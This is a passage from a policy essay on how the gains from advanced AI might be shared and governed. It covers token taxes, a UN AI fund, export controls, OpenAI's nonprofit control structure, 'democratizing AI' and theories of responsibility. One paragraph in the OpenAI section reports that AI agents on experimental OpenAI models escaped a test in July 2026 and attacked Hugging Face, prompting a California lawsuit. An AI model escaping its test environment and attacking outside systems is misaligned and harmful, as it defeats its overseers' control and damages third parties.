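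Irwin and colleagues say that researchers have yet to solve the first two steps, so for now every audit would need the last step, which companies will resist. Some AI developers also own the cloud their models run on, so they would be checking themselves. And a business that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud provider to report it.

A simpler tax might achieve much of what a token tax would. Kenya has charged 16 per cent value-added tax on digital services from abroad since before ChatGPT was released. The tax is based on the price billed, so nobody needs to count tokens.

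The greater limitation is that poor countries don't spend much on AI. If 2 million Kenyans paid $5 a month for it, a 10 per cent tax would raise $12 million a year, or about 20 cents for each person in the country. If 100 million Americans paid $20 a month, the same tax would raise $2.4 billion, or about $7 each. People with free accounts have no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt small AI companies, as well as sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment. A country could tax businesses too, but that would make AI more expensive for the local firms it hopes will use it.

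The tax could also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. If companies pass it on to customers, those who can barely afford AI may stop using it. Irwin and colleagues list this among the questions economists should study before anyone sets a rate.

American pressure is another obstacle to a token tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against several countries that tried to tax big technology companies' local sales. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. If Canada couldn't keep such a tax, Kenya would probably struggle to. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, because the European Union has managed to enforce technology laws that the US government disliked. UN members are negotiating a tax convention that will include rules for cross-border services, but the United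 States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The token tax is still a research proposal, and no country appears to have adopted it.

### A UN fund, shared chips and open models

In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills for AI. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for it. The fund would help countries use and adapt AI, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

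A fund for AI would rely on voluntary contributions from governments, companies and charities, with no penalty for those that didn't contribute. The Global Fund, which helped bring HIV drugs to millions of people, also depends on voluntary pledges. In November 2025 it asked for $18 billion for three years and got promises of about $11 billion, even though it could show donors the lives it had already saved, which a fund for AI can't yet do.

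Governments and companies can also share computing power directly. A university in Malawi, for example, might want to improve an open model's Chichewa. It has speakers who can collect recordings, but it has no suitable chips, and no company expects to earn much from the result. A few months of free time in a foreign data centre could be enough. The university would keep its model even if the data centre's owner later withdrew access, whereas a hospital that ran its daily services there would have them disrupted.

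Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could create this sort of dependence by promising computing power, then take it back or attach conditions, such as a ban on developing rival models, once others had built their services around it. They suggest starting with low-risk offerings, such as internet connections and AI tools for health or farming.

China and the United States have both said they want to share AI. China made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 the United States joined a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. That would buy 2,500 advanced chips at $40,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Since 2025 American policy has focused more on selling American chips and models abroad. Buyers may still gain a lot, but the profits go to the sellers. *The Politics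 of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that the rivalry between the two countries strongly influences where the benefits of AI end up.

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Only one developer has to agree to release a model, and once people have copied it, nobody can easily take it back. But the developer can keep the next version private, and releasing a model doesn't give its users a share of the profits from better ones.

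### When governments cut off access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare described the broader arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A clinic in Nairobi that relied on one of those models would have lost it for nearly three weeks, and neither the clinic nor Kenya's government had any say. The clinic could probably have managed with an older model, but perhaps not if it had already handed over work that no other model and nobody on its staff could do.

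Some people never had access. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their chatbots from Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

Restrictions aimed at a rival can also affect countries outside the dispute. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The best open-weight models now come from China. If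 they improve more slowly, a start-up in Lagos that builds on them will fall further behind its competitors abroad.

In October 2026, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, and people abroad could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. But a government might need Beijing's permission to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, where nobody abroad could switch it off. The draft would therefore restrict the kind of access that makes other countries less dependent on China.

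There are good reasons for some of these limits. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help protect a hospital's computers or attack them, and future models may help people make biological weapons. Poor countries have reason to fear these dangers too, because they have fewer specialists to repair a damaged power grid and fewer hospital beds in an epidemic. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, governments can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous, just as they can't take it away from the university in Malawi.

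But these reasons apply to only part of what people want from AI. A farmer who wants to know why her maize is yellowing doesn't need a model that can hack a bank, and developers can often give the public a version with safeguards while keeping the riskier abilities for users they have checked. Security is an even weaker reason for keeping the profits, because a government that may be right to withhold a model from another country can still send the people there a share of the money. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence is dangerous, she bears part of the risk, and they think fairness entitles her to part of the benefit. Her claim would be just as strong if her country were considered too risky to receive the technology.

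### Trading benefits for safety

Leading countries might share more if they got something in return. Dennis and colleagues discuss a bargain in which countries that accept common safety rules receive access to AI or part of the profits. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* similarly combines redistribution and technological help with measures to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. A country that could count on a share would also have less reason to rush to build a risky system of its own.

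The usual model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. It is a mixed precedent, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern that sharing AI technology could bring a country that was far behind close enough to join the race. Sharing money is safer in this respect, though a government can spend it on chips.

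Neither of the two international appeals of November 2026 seems to offer such a bargain. On 23 November Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports commitments to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared warnings about serious incidents. These commitments could prevent harm in poor countries as well as rich ones, but they wouldn't move money or chips across borders. The United States and China, whose companies have most of the gains to share, didn't sign the Paris Call.

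Even if the leading countries wanted to pay others to cooperate on AI safety, the bargain might do little for the poorest people. The leading countries would have most reason to pay governments that could cause trouble, for example by building dangerous AI, hosting a rival's data centres or refusing to sell minerals. Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, can do very little of this. And if payments depended on a government's obedience, people living under a dictator who broke the rules would lose their share because of a decision they could not change.

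## Who decides, and who is responsible for changing the outcome?

Even outside a dictatorship, people could lose their share of AI's gains because someone else decides to cut it off. Anyone living on a basic income or monthly payments from an AI company might be far richer than they are today and still live under domination, because others could stop the money.

### Is a good income enough?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master never interferes, but he could start tomorrow and nobody would stop him, so the slave isn't free. The slave also has good reason to keep the master happy. A woman who lives on $12 a day from an AI company might likewise hesitate to protest against its new data centre, even if the company has never punished anyone.

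Other philosophers think having a say matters only as a means to welfare. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, so we should share out political power in whatever way produces the best results. On this view, a farmer on $3 a day who would rather have another $2 than a vote on AI policy isn't making a mistake. She may also doubt that one vote among billions would change anything.

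But even someone who cares only about welfare should care how easily others can stop a payment. Suppose a company pays $10 a day, with a one-in-twenty chance each year that the payments stop for good. Over twenty years, the expected payment averages about $6.40 a day. A guaranteed $8 would be worth more and let a family plan. The two views disagree only about a payer who is certain to keep paying. No real company or government can offer that certainty, as the refugee Azmat found when the aid stopped.

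People can be protected from domination without voting on every decision. A court that can order a company to resume payments may protect the woman better than a yearly vote would. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over their dismissal. The ruling didn't give the moderators any control over Meta, but it made the company answerable to a Kenyan court.

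Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that widespread access to technology could itself stop some people from imposing their will on others. This is more plausible for a model that people can download and keep than for a free account that its provider can close.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI, which promised AGI for all of humanity, has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, since its restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

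Those percentages have probably shifted as new investors have come in, but the Foundation's control doesn't depend on them, because it holds a special class of stock that lets it choose all the company's directors. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. They see this as a risk that investors should know about, though it is reassuring for anyone who worries about investors taking over.

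The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this rule the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a release and had met no resistance.

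There are several reasons to doubt that this control is as strong as it looks:

- *The two boards are almost the same.* Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings without a vote.
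- *The committee may lack staff.* Its members work part time, and in September Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.
- *Formal power has failed before.* In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Investors also influence OpenAI without choosing its directors, because it needs their money. In the spring of 2026, it raised $122 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. So far, this condition hasn't made OpenAI go public. Altman said in September that the company would not do so in 2026 because it wanted to put safety first (Revell,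 *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026).

The restructuring also changed who would receive an enormous profit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that under the old rules, the non-profit would have received any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake. An investor with $10 million could therefore have made at most $1 billion, but the restructuring removed that limit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* argues that the company's commercial success will pay for good works, because the Foundation's shares will also rise in value. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on technical work to make AI safer.

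The Foundation had about $167 billion in holdings at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, and gave away about $41 million that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It gave away about one dollar for every four thousand it held, though it had held its new shares for only two months.

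None of these arrangements gives humanity a vote. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. One recent appointee, David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, is Colombian, so not all of the board comes from rich countries. But people in Colombia can't remove him, and Not For Private Gain notes that his company is a significant OpenAI customer.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence over OpenAI's restructuring than any other outsiders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Voters in the two states elect them, and the states together have about half a per cent of the world's people.

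Those officials can still act. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September. The state has since sued both the company and the Foundation, alleging in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If the state wins, the Foundation could be liable along with the company it was supposed to oversee.

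### Other companies, governments and the UN

Control is more concentrated at some of OpenAI's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and the two founders of Google have a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic set up a trust to choose most of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This limits investors' power, but the public doesn't choose the trustees.

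Governments can overrule any of these companies, as the United States did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But only a few governments have leading AI companies within their borders. Most of the others have to negotiate for access, and they aren't assured a place in the negotiations. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Seven rich countries, with less than a tenth of the world's people, took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

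Countries are more equal in the UN General Assembly, where Malawi's vote counts as much as America's. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States against, to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI with no more than two members from any country. But the panel can only assess evidence and publish reports. The Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding either, so countries have equal votes in a body with little power over what AI companies do. The Security Council can make decisions that bind countries, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

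### What "democratizing AI" can mean

AI companies often say they are democratizing AI. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI lists "Democratization" first among its five principles. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024), the philosopher Ting-an Lin examines what the phrase could mean and asks whether each version would reduce structural injustice.

One version is to let more people *use* AI. This can help. For example, Google developed a system that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease and introduced it in India, which has far too few eye doctors. But wider use also spreads any harm a system does, such as producing racial stereotypes or faked sexual images of women.

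Another version is to let more people *develop* AI. In 2014 Apple released a "comprehensive" health app that couldn't track menstrual cycles. A design team with more women might have noticed the omission. Companies can lower the barriers by sharing their models, as Meta did with researchers in 2022. Lin warns that sharing models may change less than it seems to, because systems built on the same model can repeat the same mistakes. If every lender in Atieno's district built its loan software on one model, she could apply to five banks and get the same refusal from each.

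Developers can also invite the people affected by a system to help design it. Lin reports some successes, such as translation tools for languages with little written material. But she cites a survey of company laboratories that found participants usually had no power to decide anything.

The third version is to let more people govern AI. Elected governments are the obvious way to do this, but industry and the rich have unusual influence over them. Direct votes avoid some of that influence, though a majority can outvote the minority that a system harms. Lin is more hopeful about mini-publics, in which organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them information and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. Britain's National Institute for Health Research held two in 2019 on how far doctors should trade an AI system's accuracy for explanations they can understand. But somebody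 else usually chooses the question and can ignore their recommendations.

Lin uses the term *democracy washing* for vague uses of "democratizing" that protect a practice from scrutiny. In that paper, she would keep the word for all three versions, as long as people say which they mean. A separate essay by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and Lin says it should mean collective governance. This stricter use seems better for public debate, because a company that gives everyone a free chatbot can say it has widened access without implying that anyone else now has a vote.

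Lin's three versions leave out profits, which other researchers list separately. Adding them makes it easier to sort the current proposals:

| What the proposal widens | Examples | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A "personal AGI" for everyone; free accounts | The provider, which sets the terms and can close accounts |
| Development | Open-weight models; shared computing power | Whoever trains the next model or owns the chips |
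| Profits | The Windfall Clause; token taxes; Anthropic's public benefit fund | The company for voluntary payments; governments for taxes |
| Control | Public votes on company boards; safety committees that can halt a release | Whoever appoints the people with those powers |

Some proposals belong in more than one row. Sanders's bill would give Americans a share of AI companies' profits and, through their government, half the votes in those companies, but it would give a farmer in Malawi neither. Most of the proposals that would reach her would expand the use of AI or share money, and hardly any would give her control.

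### An experiment with public input

There have been a few attempts to let the public influence an AI model directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a *constitution*, a set of written principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. Acosta-Navas and her co-authors count this project, Collective Constitutional AI, among the promising moves towards collective governance.

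Participants used an online platform called Polis to propose rules and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that had broad support in both. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model based on the public's constitution was about as good at language and maths as the one based on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

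The experiment had one small effect on a product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the experiment for it. So a suggestion from people outside the company changed a widely used system. But Anthropic chose the question, limited the experiment to one country, and decided what to adopt.

The method also avoided the hardest disagreements. One group favoured putting the common good ahead of individual preferences and the other favoured individual liberty, so the constitution included neither principle. Relying on consensus is sensible for writing rules that most people can accept, but it would work poorly for deciding how to share the gains from AGI, because people who stand to lose money are unlikely to agree.

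### Three views of responsibility

If nobody designed an unjust outcome, it isn't obvious who should fix it. Courts usually look for the person who caused a harm. Young thought this approach worked badly for structural injustice and proposed a *social connection model* instead. As Lin explains, people are responsible because they "contribute by their actions to the processes that produce unjust outcomes". They needn't feel guilty, but they have a duty to join others in changing those processes.

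This duty isn't the same for everyone. In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young suggests that people ask how much *power* they have over the process, how much *privilege* they get from it, and how strong their *interest* in changing it is. A fourth question is about their *collective ability*, meaning whether they belong to a group, such as a union or a church, that could act together. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have an interest in change. Young argues that they often understand the problem best and shouldn't have to wait for others to solve it.

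Young avoided blame partly because accused people tend to defend themselves instead of helping. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that this lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, we can surely blame them next year.

McKeown goes further in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). She thinks powerful agents deserve blame for injustices that are avoidable or deliberate. Saying that a multinational company and a shopper share responsibility for a sweatshop hides the difference between them. On her view, ordinary people's main task is to put pressure on the powerful.

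Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if governments fail to protect human rights, the duty to do so can pass to whoever is able to help. They also discuss the view that everyone has this duty from the start but can choose how to fulfil it. Both views can place duties on "technologists". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this word for anyone with authority over a technology's design, funding, management or deployment, including investors and policymakers as well as engineers.

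The low pay and distress of content moderators in Kenya show where these views agree and where they differ.

Suppose an AI company relies on 1,000 moderators in Kenya who work for a contractor and earn $250 a month. Doubling their pay would cost the company $3 million a year, a trivial sum if it has raised billions. On Young's model, the company has a large share of the responsibility because it has both power and privilege. McKeown would also blame it for not using a cheap remedy. On Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument, the company must help if Kenya's government fails to protect the workers, whether or not the company caused their problems. Only this last argument clearly extends to a farmer with no connection to the company.

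Kenya's government can set a minimum wage and enforce safety rules, but the contractor might then move to Uganda. Young's question about collective ability applies here, because the two countries could set the same rules together. How much blame Kenya's government deserves depends on what it could realistically have done. The American government has less excuse, since it could require its companies to check their contractors wherever they are. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, a government that fails in its duty still has that duty even if a company steps in.

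**An ordinary user.** A teacher in Leeds who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gains a little from the moderators' work. Cancelling her account would achieve almost nothing. On Young's model, she could do more by persuading her union to campaign for decent contracts. McKeown wouldn't blame her for the moderators' pay. She isn't a technologist in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's sense, but she would arguably become one if her school put her in charge of choosing its AI system.

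The three views are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Blame is useful against a company that could have acted, and it can support a lawsuit. But a company can pay a fine without raising anyone's wages, and blaming someone doesn't make them responsible for a problem that no single agent could have solved. Young's model is more useful for such problems because it gives people a responsibility to organise, though it doesn't specify how much is enough.

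### Does asking companies to help give them more power?

If duties to humanity pass to companies, and a company may choose how to fulfil them, it also chooses whom to help, for how long and on what conditions. Suppose an AI company runs a free medical service for all of Malawi, and the government closes its own telephone advice line to save money. The company's service might save many lives. But the next time the government thinks about taxing the company, it will have to consider what would happen if the service stopped.

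Helping the people who are supposed to supervise AI raises a similar worry. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI offered tools, training and expertise to bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. These bodies probably need the help, and few others could provide it. But OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, so it would be training people to scrutinise work it profits from. An overseer who learned about AI mainly from OpenAI might not know which questions the company would prefer to avoid.

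Refusing such help would often be worse for the people who need it. A patient in Malawi can't wait for a perfect health ministry. Many powerful people have also helped others without gaining power over them. Volvo's seat belt saved many lives but gave the company no power over drivers, because it couldn't take the design back. Releasing an open-weight model is similar because the developer can't take it back, but it is much riskier if the model is dangerous.

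The danger therefore comes mainly from help that the giver can withdraw. Companies can reduce this danger by signing contracts that recipients can enforce in a local court, giving notice before ending a service, or paying into a fund that somebody else controls. They can also accept taxes, which let a government decide how to spend the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest in a footnote that technologists may have a duty to help build fair legal institutions as well as to provide benefits. That duty would be hard to reconcile with lobbying against any law that would bind them.

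Outsiders also need a way to check whether companies do what they promise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about safety, but the standard also works for sharing benefits. A company could publish how much it has given, to whom, and whether recipients could have criticised the company without losing the money.
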